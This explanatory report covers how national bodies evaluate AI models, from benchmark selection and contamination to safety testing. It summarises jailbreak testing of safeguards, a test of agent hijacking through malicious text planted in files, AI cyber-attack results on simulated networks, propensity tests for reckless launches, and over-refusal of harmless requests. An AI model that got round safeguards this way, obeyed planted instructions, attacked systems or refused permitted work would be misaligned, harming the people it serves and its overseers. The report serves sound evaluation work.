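# Evaluating AI Models in National Research Programmes: Capability Tests, Safety Tests and Shared Test Infrastructure

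## Who evaluates AI models with public money, and what an evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a planned test of an AI model, or of a product that contains one, meant to inform a decision. Developers run most of these tests on their own models. Governments have tested narrower kinds of software for decades, and since 2023 they have also set up bodies to test the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Depending on the body, the aim is to decide which domestic developers to fund, learn what the strongest models can do, check whether a company has broken the law, or work out how to measure such things. Much of this work reaches the public as a percentage, whose meaning depends on how the evaluators produced it.

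### From one test item to a percentage

In an invented test item, a clinic has 240 doses of a vaccine, throws away 5 per cent of them as spoiled and then uses 36 a day. The model has to work out on which day the clinic runs out. A model replies that 228 doses remain, that 228 divided by 36 is about 6.3, and that the clinic runs out on day six. The arithmetic is right, but six days use only 216 doses, so the last 12 go on day seven. The model scores 0 because its answer does not match the answer key, which is seven.

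A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a scoring rule. If a benchmark has 500 items and a model scores 1 on 410 of them and 0 on the other 90, its result is 82 per cent. If the rule instead gave half a point for sound working with a wrong conclusion, and 40 of the 90 misses qualified, the same answers would earn 430 points, or 86 per cent. Anyone who compares two published scores on one benchmark therefore needs to know whether both evaluators marked the same way.

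Evaluators use both multiple-choice and open questions. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, multiple-choice questions are easy to mark by machine, but open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do. Subject experts write rubrics for the open questions, describing what a full or partly correct answer contains. A language model, called a model judge, applies the rubrics, and the institute calibrates its judges against marks from human experts. Even then, it advises against strong claims based on automated tests alone.

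### Models, applications and agents

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turns an input into an output. An application is a product built around a model, such as a benefits office's chatbot, with its own instructions, data, tools and users. A single model can be used in hundreds of applications and behave differently in each, so a good score for the model gives the benefits office only part of the information it needs. Singapore's AI Safety Institute has written separate advice on testing whole systems. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises that advice, which is that evaluators should build realistic test environments and measure how a system reached a result as well as the result.

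An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and taking many steps towards a goal. To test an agent, evaluators need an environment in which it can act. The AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a piece of text that the evaluators have hidden in a target computer system. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the flag or does not, but building the environment can be much harder. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US measurement laboratory, described one example (NIST, 2026). The US government's AI testing centre wanted to see whether malicious text planted in an agent's working material could hijack the agent, so it built a copy of an office software suite from scratch and filled it with thousands of machine-written user files.

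Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it, so an evaluator can test it without the developer's permission. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters, and outsiders test the model through the developer's own service, on terms the developer sets. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes open-weight models, which Chinese developers increasingly produce, as easy to adopt and difficult to control after release.

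Tests also differ in what a high score means. A capability test measures what a model can do when the evaluator has set it up to do well. A safety test measures whether a model can cause harm, whether it tends to, or whether a safeguard such as a trained refusal stops it. The two kinds overlap in tests such as capture-the-flag tasks, which measure hacking skill. A high score would encourage a company hoping to sell a security tool but concern a ministry worried about attacks on hospitals.

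Many evaluations use methods other than benchmarks. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from a model or get round its safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task using the model with how well they do it using existing tools such as internet search. Both methods take far more labour than a benchmark and test a narrower range of things, but they come closer to real use. An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, tests or procedures against a stated standard. An auditor may run new tests, or may only examine the records of tests the developer has already run.

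### Four public roles

France's national evaluation institute, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start by identifying what decision the evaluation will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step, according to the AI Security Institute's summary of work by partner bodies. Asking about the decision is also the best way to tell public evaluators apart, because their names and methods are similar.

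Research funders test AI models to choose which developers to fund. South Korea's government, for example, runs a competition among domestic developers whose models it supports. A funder therefore needs a ranking fine enough to separate close rivals. How those rivals compare with the best models abroad may matter politically, but it does not determine who gets the next grant.

National institutes test models that others have built, mostly for the benefit of their own governments. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best documented. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says the institute is not a regulator, will not label any system "safe" and is not responsible for decisions to release models. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says the institute had tested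 more than 30 models by April 2026 and that its purpose is to inform government decisions. Canada, Singapore, Japan and Australia have similar institutes.

The American centre has a broader brief than its counterparts. NIST listed among its aims promoting the adoption of American AI, protecting that AI from adversaries and tracking competition with China. Its tests reflect those aims. They cover software engineering, mathematics and general reasoning, as well as cyber, chemical and biological capabilities that matter to national security. The centre also evaluates leading Chinese models soon after they appear. Because their aims differ, the British and American governments could use the same cyber score to make quite different decisions.

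A regulator tests AI models to enforce rules. The European Commission's AI Office, which applies the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, may have to defend a test result against a company that disputes it, so its tests need more thorough documentation than a briefing for ministers would.

A measurement institute supplies tests for others to use. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory tests only the systems that their owners submit (NIST, 2024). The main users of the results are the participants, who learn how their system compared with others on the same data and under the same conditions, then adjust it and submit again.

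A state, or even a single agency, can hold several of these roles. In March 2026 NIST presented both the testing centre and the Information Technology Laboratory as parts of its AI programme. The laboratory publishes the results for every system it evaluates, though participants can remain anonymous. The centre's agreements with leading developers provide for confidential sharing of results, so that developers can repair weak safeguards. Secrecy makes sense when the finding is a working method of attack, but it would defeat the purpose of a common test.

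### From common tests to national institutes

Government-run common tests are much older than chatbots. NIST has for decades evaluated algorithms for biometrics (recognising people by face, fingerprint or similar traits), multimedia and information retrieval (searching large collections of documents). The method has changed little. NIST sets the task, data, measures and rules, and any team that can comply with the rules may enter. The cycle usually ends with a workshop where participants compare approaches. According to NIST, sharing the task and data lowers the cost of research for everyone and shows which lines of work look promising.

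At the institutes founded from 2023 onwards, the evaluator instead chooses which models to test. The UK created the first, under the name AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, around the time it hosted the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute focused on systems likely to match or beat the best then available. It could not wait for entries because its job, in the words of its founding paper, was to "minimise surprise".

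It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In July 2026 the government broke up its parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the Prime Minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a financial year and more than 100 technical staff, on a page that still names the old department and an earlier director. De Zoete and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its present directors. In October 2026 HM Treasury, the finance ministry, promised an additional £120 million, according to its *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

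The American centre has been less stable. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is the name on most of its technical documents. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The latest change probably follows from President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence, described in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). In June 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned the next month after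 three months in the job, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The institutes formed an international network in 2024. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names, though the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept it.

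The network's new name fits its work. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint technical guidance. It is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they neither develop nor use. It covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, adjust the set-up until a test shows what a model can really do, and keep logs. Members plan to work on agents next.

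### Why a state tests at all

The British government argued for public testing of AI models even though developers already publish scores, often dozens for each new model, and know their models better than any official does. Its first reason was that no common standard of quality or consistency governed developers' own safety research. In 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. A company also decides which risks to look for. An outside evaluator with no commercial stake can look for different risks and can test several companies' models with the same procedure.

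The national security argument is narrower but stronger. To judge whether a model's advice on a biological agent would help an attacker, an evaluator needs to know what attackers lack, and some of that knowledge is secret. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology concluded that only governments can run such evaluations. On similar reasoning, the US centre chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security. This argument does not justify using public money to repeat general capability tests, such as mathematics benchmarks, that other organisations have already run.

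Sceptics reply that public bodies lack the access, staff and speed to add much. Their objection about access had some merit early on. In 2024 British MPs raised concerns over press reports that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, despite the voluntary undertakings at Bletchley Park, Computer Weekly reported. Two years later a minister told Parliament that the institute was receiving recent core frontier models in advance, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. But the arrangement is still voluntary, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out in November 2026 that goodwill does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

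Staffing varies too much between countries for a general verdict. An organisation with more than 100 technical staff is a serious research group. The American centre is "tiny", has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) calls for the government to rebuild its expertise.

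Even well-staffed evaluators struggle to test models quickly enough. In its early account of its methods, the AI Security Institute said a light, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the deepest round took several weeks. A model handed over ten days before launch will therefore get only the light round. The institute called doing rigorous work on tight schedules before release a key challenge.

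Another criticism is that good tests may not lead to action. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, judged that the UK institute had world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). This is hard to dispute as a description of the UK institute's legal powers, but the institute was founded to advise the government, and it has had some influence there. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, read to a parliamentary committee from the UK institute's letter to him, which warned that AI capabilities could outrun the ability to control them. He then set out four principles, including independent verification of developers' risk management (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). The letter described its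 own conclusion as highly uncertain, and Burnham said that conversations with the companies had also moved him.

A public evaluator that is independent of AI companies may still be subject to political influence. PBS News reported that officials at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Because the centre no longer publishes its research, outsiders have little means of checking whether the new reporting line affects what it tests or finds.

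## Setting the question and choosing capability benchmarks

No benchmark directly measures whether a new model is good enough for a research ministry. Evaluators first need to establish which decision the test will inform, then choose which ability to measure and what to leave out. If they start with a list of famous benchmarks instead, they will probably measure whatever those benchmarks happen to cover.

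### From a ministry's question to a construct

In a hypothetical South Korean ministry, 200 grant officers read research proposals of up to 40 pages, check that applicants are eligible and write summaries for review panels. The head of grants will decide whether to start a six-month pilot of an open-weight model, which the ministry would run on its own servers.

The next step, as INESIA advises, is to work out which results would change that decision. If the head of grants would start the pilot whether the model scored 60 or 90 per cent, the ministry doesn't need to pay for the test. If she would cancel the pilot for a score below 85 per cent, she should write that threshold down before anyone sees a score, because it is tempting to lower it when a favoured model has just missed it.

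Evaluators also need to specify what they mean by "this model". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a system's fixed attributes, such as its name, version and parameters, from the test conditions, such as its settings, its tools and the amount of text it may produce. The ministry would run a compressed copy without web search, so it can learn little from a score that the developer obtained from the full-sized model with a search tool. The purpose of the test also determines how hard evaluators should try to get the best performance from the model. According to the AI Security Institute, some objectives call for best-case performance and others for performance in the expected use. A research funder interested in a model's potential wants the best case, while the ministry mostly wants to know how the model will perform in its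 officers' everyday work.

The evaluators can then define the construct, the ability or behaviour that the test should measure. *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, asks for a precise, operational definition, a statement of scope that includes what is not covered, and separate measurement of any sub-components. "Reads proposals well" meets none of these requirements. A usable definition would be that, given a Korean proposal and a question an officer might ask, the model gives the answer a trained officer would give and cites the right page, or reports that the proposal does not contain the answer.

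Even this definition requires the model to find the passage, follow the science and work in Korean. If one test covers all three abilities and the model does badly, the ministry will not know whether to look for a model with better Korean or to drop the idea.

The scoring rule needs a separate decision. Carro and colleagues distinguish the criterion, the quality that makes an answer good, from the metric, the formula that puts a number on it. Evaluators who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the formula suits the purpose. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proposals are ineligible. Model A flags 45 of them, along with 105 eligible ones. Model B flags 30 of them and only 3 eligible ones. Accuracy, the share of proposals classified correctly, is 89 per cent for A and 97.7 per cent for B. But a program that flagged nothing would score 95 per cent, which is higher than A. If an officer checks every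 flag by hand, A is probably the more useful model, since it catches 15 more ineligible proposals but requires only 117 more checks. The International Network makes the same point about hiring software, where one employer may fear missing strong candidates and another may fear wasting time on weak ones.

Finally, the evaluators list what they are leaving out, to limit what anyone can later claim from the score. The ministry's list might include whether officers come to trust the summaries too much, whether the model treats applicants from small universities fairly, and whether hostile text in a proposal could manipulate the model. Some of these belong in safety tests or in a test of the finished application.

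### When a benchmark's name misleads

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures its construct and not something else. One of the best-known benchmarks, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), can measure things other than the language understanding in its name. Its items are four-option questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics, and many come from exams. A Korean lawyer with perfect English could understand every word of a question about American contract law and still get it wrong. A model could answer the same question correctly because it remembers the rule, or because the other three options look implausible.

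MMLU therefore mainly tests exam knowledge and skill at multiple-choice questions. A model that knows a lot will often be useful, but a high MMLU score does not show that it can follow a long document or explain a grant rule to an applicant.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences, examines how well each benchmark's tasks reflect the ability it is meant to measure. It also offers a checklist for building new benchmarks. Its warning about weak links between tasks and abilities matters for policy as well as science, because a ministry that relies on an invalid benchmark can make a bad decision even when the score is accurate. The sample comes from peer-reviewed venues, so benchmarks that companies publish in marketing material are unlikely to be better on average.

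An evaluator can usefully check a benchmark in an afternoon by reading 30 items and asking whether a model without the ability could get each one right and whether a model with the ability could get it wrong. It also helps to compare the benchmark with others meant to measure the same ability. If the same ten models rank very differently on two tests of "scientific reasoning", at least one of the tests is measuring something else.

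Deciding to mark automatically can damage validity before anyone chooses a benchmark. The International Network warns that this decision favours abilities that a machine can easily score. For the ministry, multiple-choice questions about research methods would be much cheaper to mark than summaries, even though the officers spend their days writing summaries. The network advises evaluators to justify any decision to automate.

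A test has external validity if its results hold up in real conditions, and an otherwise valid test can lack it. External validity has legal weight in Europe, where the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their model evaluations have it, along with internal validity and reproducibility.

### Checking the candidates

Two official documents cover the choice of benchmarks. The American one is NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft is for technical staff at organisations that test AI systems, and it covers objectives and benchmark selection through to reporting. NIST recommends benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but accepts that benchmarks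 cannot meet every objective.

The draft does not seem to have a final version yet. The International Network's document of July 2026 builds on it and still links to the draft, and in early December NIST's list of updates from its AI centre showed no replacement. The list is weak evidence, because it also leaves out the January announcement. Anyone writing a contract that refers to AI 800-2 should check its status and cite the version by date. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft issued in November, covers another kind of test, which measures how much a model improves people's performance. It is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

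The International Network's procedure starts with a survey of public benchmarks. Two free software packages, Inspect from the UK institute and Moonshot from Singapore, come with many of them installed. This convenience may tempt evaluators to use benchmarks that have nothing to do with the decision. The network therefore asks them to record what they expect each candidate benchmark to measure and how that relates to their objective.

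Checking how directly a benchmark measures the capability of interest eliminates the most candidates. A benchmark may measure the capability itself, measure something related to it, or predict an outcome that matters, and each of these needs different evidence. For a direct measure, the evaluator checks that the items cover the relevant tasks in a realistic format. For a related measure, the evaluator needs an argument from subject experts about why the two abilities go together. For a prediction, the evaluator should have data showing that models with higher scores did better at the job itself.

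The right difficulty for a benchmark depends on the models under test. A benchmark cannot rank the candidates if they all pass or all fail. But a ministry that only needs to know whether a model meets a minimum standard can use items that would be far too easy for ranking the world's best models.

Judging the quality of the items takes longer because someone has to read them. The network recommends inspecting them by hand where possible and prefers a varied set, so that a quirk shared by a few items cannot distort the whole result. Three hundred questions from a single textbook, for example, would share that book's errors and style. Having more items also makes it easier to tell whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

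Scores are hard to interpret on their own, so the network recommends comparing them with a baseline such as human performance. A result of 10 per cent could be excellent on unsolved research problems but very poor on a driving theory test. The baseline also has to be reliable. If the ministry asks only three officers to answer its questions and one performs unusually badly, the human score will be misleading. A dozen officers working under normal time limits would give it a useful baseline.

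Cost is the last item on the network's list, and it includes human labour as well as computing. A benchmark that other organisations have already used can help keep cost down, because the ministry's team can check its set-up by running the benchmark once on a model with a published score. If the team's score is very different, there is probably a mistake in the set-up.

### How much testing is enough

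INESIA advises evaluators with few resources to start with light tests, which quickly show whether anything is worth examining in depth, and to state the limits of their work in every report. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, gives a fuller version of the idea. Nine of its authors work at the European AI Office, although the European Commission says in *New paper in Science* (2026) that the views are personal.

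The starting point is proportionality, a principle of EU law that requires public measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply all three requirements to AI evaluations. An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question, which requires it to be realistic, specific to that risk, rigorous, and sensitive enough to detect a meaningful change in performance. It is necessary if no other evaluation provides at least as much information with less burden. It is balanced if the information is worth the burden, given how risky the model seems and how large its developer is.

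They illustrate this with an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest of the three benchmarks they compare. It gives the model direct access to the relevant pieces of code, in which the test's makers planted flaws. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions, but evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems. CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. None of the three makes another redundant, because none provides as much information as another at a lower cost.

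The choice therefore depends on what the evaluator already suspects. A regulator could begin with HonestCyberEval and require one of the others only if it saw signs of higher risk. A clear failure is informative, because a model that cannot exploit a flaw when shown the right code is unlikely to manage it in a real attack. Success shows much less, because a real attacker gets no such help. The same reasoning applies to a buyer such as the ministry, except that failing an easy test, which would reassure a regulator, gives the ministry a reason to send the model back.

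A light test saves effort only if two conditions hold. First, a failure has to come from the model and not from a clumsy prompt or a missing tool, which depends on running the test properly. Second, at least one candidate has to have a realistic chance of failing. If every serious candidate will pass, the test only adds a step, and the evaluator should go straight to a harder one.

The framework helps organise an argument but is less able to settle it, because researchers still lack methods for deciding when two evaluations are equally effective or how much information is enough, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge. A developer and a regulator could agree on every principle and still disagree about whether CyberGym was worth its cost. The paper makes the modest and sensible request that people who build evaluations publish what each one costs and how it compares with the alternatives.

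### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering answers. Saturation means that the best models score too high on a benchmark to be told apart. A benchmark can have both problems, but they need different remedies.

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. Usually only the developer can do this, and a simple text search will miss paraphrases and translations. An outsider can give the model the first half of an item and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the item, though a model that does not reproduce the text may still have learned the answer.

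New questions give an outsider a better test for prior exposure. In an invented case, a model scores 88 per cent on 200 published questions and 74 per cent on 200 new ones by the same writers. The new questions could be harder, so the evaluators also test an older model whose training ended before the published set came out. It scores 61 per cent on the published questions and 59 per cent on the new ones. If any difference in difficulty affects both models equally, it explains about 2 points of the 14-point gap, and prior exposure is the most likely explanation for the other 12.

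Answers can also leak during a test if a model with web access finds the answer key. Hugging Face's *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025) reports that about 3 per cent of benchmark questions can be retrieved directly from public sources, and that performance falls by 15 per cent once that leakage is removed. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, takes these figures from other people's analyses. The fall probably refers to the leaked questions alone, because 3 per cent of the items can change an overall score by at most 3 points, which is too little to explain a 15 per cent fall in an ordinary score.

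Evaluators can spot saturation by checking whether the gaps between the best models' scores are larger than the uncertainty in those scores. They should also read the questions that the best models still miss, because many of those may be faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.49 per cent of MMLU's questions contained errors. A flawless model would therefore disagree with the answer key fairly often, and would have to reproduce the key's mistakes to earn the last few points.

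Keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination, and the International Network recommends considering it. In July, NIST started a programme that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). However, outsiders cannot inspect private items for errors, and an evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's service sends that developer every question. Private items also saturate as quickly as public ones of the same difficulty.

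Newly written items protect against contamination for a while, but they need continued funding, and this year's set may be slightly harder than last year's. Evaluators can measure the difference by repeating a small secret group of questions each year. Harder sets address saturation, but they don't prevent leaks once published, and a country's small domestic models may all score close to zero on them. The added difficulty must also come from the skill being tested, since adding advanced physics to a reading test makes it partly a test of physics.

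### Benchmarks in a national language

Governments outside the English-speaking world also have to choose between translating an established benchmark and using one that local experts wrote in the local language.

Translation is cheaper and lets scores be compared across languages. If a model gets 85 per cent of a set right in English and 70 per cent in a careful Korean translation, the 15-point gap is a reasonable estimate of how much the change of language lowers the model's score. But translators can introduce errors, and even a perfect translation keeps the original's subject matter. Singh and colleagues extended MMLU to 42 languages in 2024 to create Global-MMLU, and found that 28 per cent of the MMLU questions they examined required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that needed geographical knowledge, 84.9 per cent concerned North America or Europe, so a model could do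 well on the Korean version while knowing little about Korea.

Global-MMLU deals with part of this problem by labelling the culturally sensitive questions, so evaluators can score them separately. NIST used a smaller edition, Global-MMLU Lite, as one of three benchmarks when it tested a statistical method on 22 leading models. The Lite edition suits that purpose well and would also suit a developer who wants to know which languages need more work.

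A ministry buying a model for its own staff should give more weight to local tests. KMMLU, for example, contains 35,030 multiple-choice questions from exams originally written in Korean. Its 45 subjects include local law and professional practice, which a translated American test would not cover. However, fewer foreign developers report scores on local tests, which leaves fewer results to compare, and past exam papers often circulate online, so contamination remains likely. For most governments, it makes sense to base the decision on a local test and use a translated one for diagnosis.

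### Choosing benchmarks for the ministry

The Korean ministry can now replace its original question with three narrower ones and look for a public benchmark for each.

| Construct | Benchmark | Why it fits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an answer in a long research document, or recognising that it is absent | QASPER, a set of questions about full research papers | Close to the officers' work, and some questions have no answer in the paper | Papers are in English and all concern language processing; public since 2021 |
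| Knowing enough science to follow a proposal | GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions | Experts wrote the questions to be hard to answer by web search | Covers only biology, chemistry and physics |
| Working with Korean professional knowledge in Korean | KMMLU | Comes from Korean exams | Does not test writing |

The ministry rejects MMLU, the benchmark its officials know best, even in Korean translation. Its only real advantage is the large number of published scores. It tests general exam knowledge, which GPQA-Diamond and KMMLU cover in forms closer to the ministry's needs. Its content is skewed towards the United States, its answer key contains errors, and strong models have long had similar scores near the maximum.

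GPQA-Diamond is also close to saturated for the strongest models, so a funder trying to rank them should use a different benchmark. It is still useful to the ministry, because a compressed model on the ministry's own servers may score much lower.

All three benchmarks are light tests that a small team could run within days, dropping any model that did badly. None of them directly measures the construct the ministry defined, so a model that passes should then be tested on 100 private questions, which officers write from closed Korean proposals. At half an hour each, writing the questions would take about 50 hours, plus time for a second officer to check the answers. The International Network's document does not cover building new tests. NIST published a draft on that subject in August 2026, with a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives, according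 to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

The head of grants would apply her 85 per cent threshold only to the private questions. If the model did well on QASPER and GPQA-Diamond but poorly on KMMLU, the ministry could look for a model with stronger Korean. If it did well on all three but scored 70 per cent on the private set, contamination may have inflated the public scores, or reading real proposals may be harder than the benchmark tasks. In either case, the pilot should not go ahead.

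## Choosing the safety tests

The Korean ministry's capability tests measure how well a model can read research proposals. Separate safety tests are needed to find out whether the same model would help an employee write malicious software, or would follow hostile instructions hidden in a proposal. Safety tests vary even more than capability tests. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, describes measurement in the field as fragmented and its governance as weak.

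The table below sorts the tests into five kinds. A pass is a reassuring result, so a model passes a dangerous-capability test if it fails at the dangerous task.

| Kind of test | What evaluators do | What a pass establishes | What a fail establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output benchmark | Send risky requests and count unsafe answers | The model handles ordinary requests of these types | Users can get harmful answers without much effort |
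| Dangerous-capability test | Help the model attempt a harmful task in an isolated environment | This set-up did not get the model to do the task | The model can do the task, at least under test conditions |
| Safeguard test | Attack the model's refusals and filters | These attackers did not get through with the time and methods they had | People with similar skills can get through |
| Propensity test | Give the model an opportunity to misbehave and watch what it does | The model behaved well in these scenarios | The model sometimes misbehaves when nobody has asked it to |
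| Uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who do not | Large gains are unlikely for people like the participants, if the study was big enough | The model makes such people better at the task |

### Harmful answers and refusals

Harmful-output benchmarks are the cheapest safety tests to run. One widely used benchmark, AILuminate, comes from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that also runs benchmarks for computer hardware. The AILuminate family has 59,624 text prompts in 12 hazard categories, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, and its basic safety test is available in English, French and Chinese. Several AI models judge the answers, and MLCommons converts the results into a grade on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

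MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, from 2025, grades 39 publicly available systems. None was rated Excellent for safety, and three were rated Very Good. The grade names can mislead because MLCommons sets the grades relative to a reference system. Good appears to cover systems that give unsafe answers to between 7.7 and 23.1 per cent of the prompts. MLCommons also withheld the systems' names, so readers can use the results to judge the state of the field but not to choose a product.

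A model could get a perfect score on a harmful-output benchmark by refusing every request. Evaluators can catch this by pairing each risky request with a harmless one on the same subject, as Lee, Maurya and colleagues did in *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark on national security and public safety. Suppose model A refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 of the harmful requests and 5 of the harmless ones. Model A has the better safety score, but a ministry whose officers summarise proposals on influenza or explosives detection would probably be better off with B.

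### Dangerous capabilities

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, then called CAISI, tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. They published their findings a week after the model's launch and a few days before Moonshot planned to release its parameters. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models.

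One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and records how far the model gets towards taking control of the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, as it never gained full control, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

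The other part was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. AISI and CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

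The evaluators switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals would not make those models look less skilled than they are. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the comparison was fair in this respect. But Kimi K3's overall rating is less certain than the others because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a broader estimate in the same month. AISI matched each leading open-weight model with the closed models that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) did about as well as the best closed models from February. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four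 to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

The gap is the time defenders have to prepare before today's best hacking skills become available without safeguards. The estimate is useful to them, but AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. Closed models also improved sharply in April 2026, and defenders cannot use the estimate to predict how soon open models will match that jump.

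Price matters too. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with a closed model.

### Safeguards under attack

In safeguard tests, testers leave the protections on and try to get past them, which is known as jailbreaking. The jailbreak version of AILuminate applies various attack techniques to risky requests and grades the answers as the basic test does. MLCommons calls the difference between the two results the "Resilience Gap". Of the 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one level and six by two. None did better than Good. A buyer who saw only the basic grades would have overestimated how well most of these systems withstand a determined user.

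A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative over time because developers can train against it and attackers can invent new methods. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a safeguard that passed AISI's testing in January might have failed it a month later.

The effort needed to break a safeguard is often more informative than a pass or fail. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A regulator can compare these estimates with the resources of the attackers it worries about.

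### How a model tends to behave

In a capability test, evaluators ask the model to do something harmful, while in a propensity test they give it an ordinary task and see whether it does anything harmful or reckless without being asked.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) uses a simple test in which the model decides whether to launch a system. It gains points if the launch succeeds, loses points if the system fails afterwards, and gets nothing if it cancels. Before deciding, it may ask for a safety report, and the prompt states how often such reports find problems.

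Suppose, for illustration, that success earns 100 points, failure loses 400, and 30 per cent of reports reveal a problem that would cause a failure. Launching without reading the report loses 50 points on average (70 minus 120), while reading it and cancelling whenever it reveals a problem gains 70. A model that skips the report is therefore reckless even by the test's own scoring. Evaluators can also vary the stakes and probabilities to find out whether a model asks for the report out of habit or because the risk justifies it.

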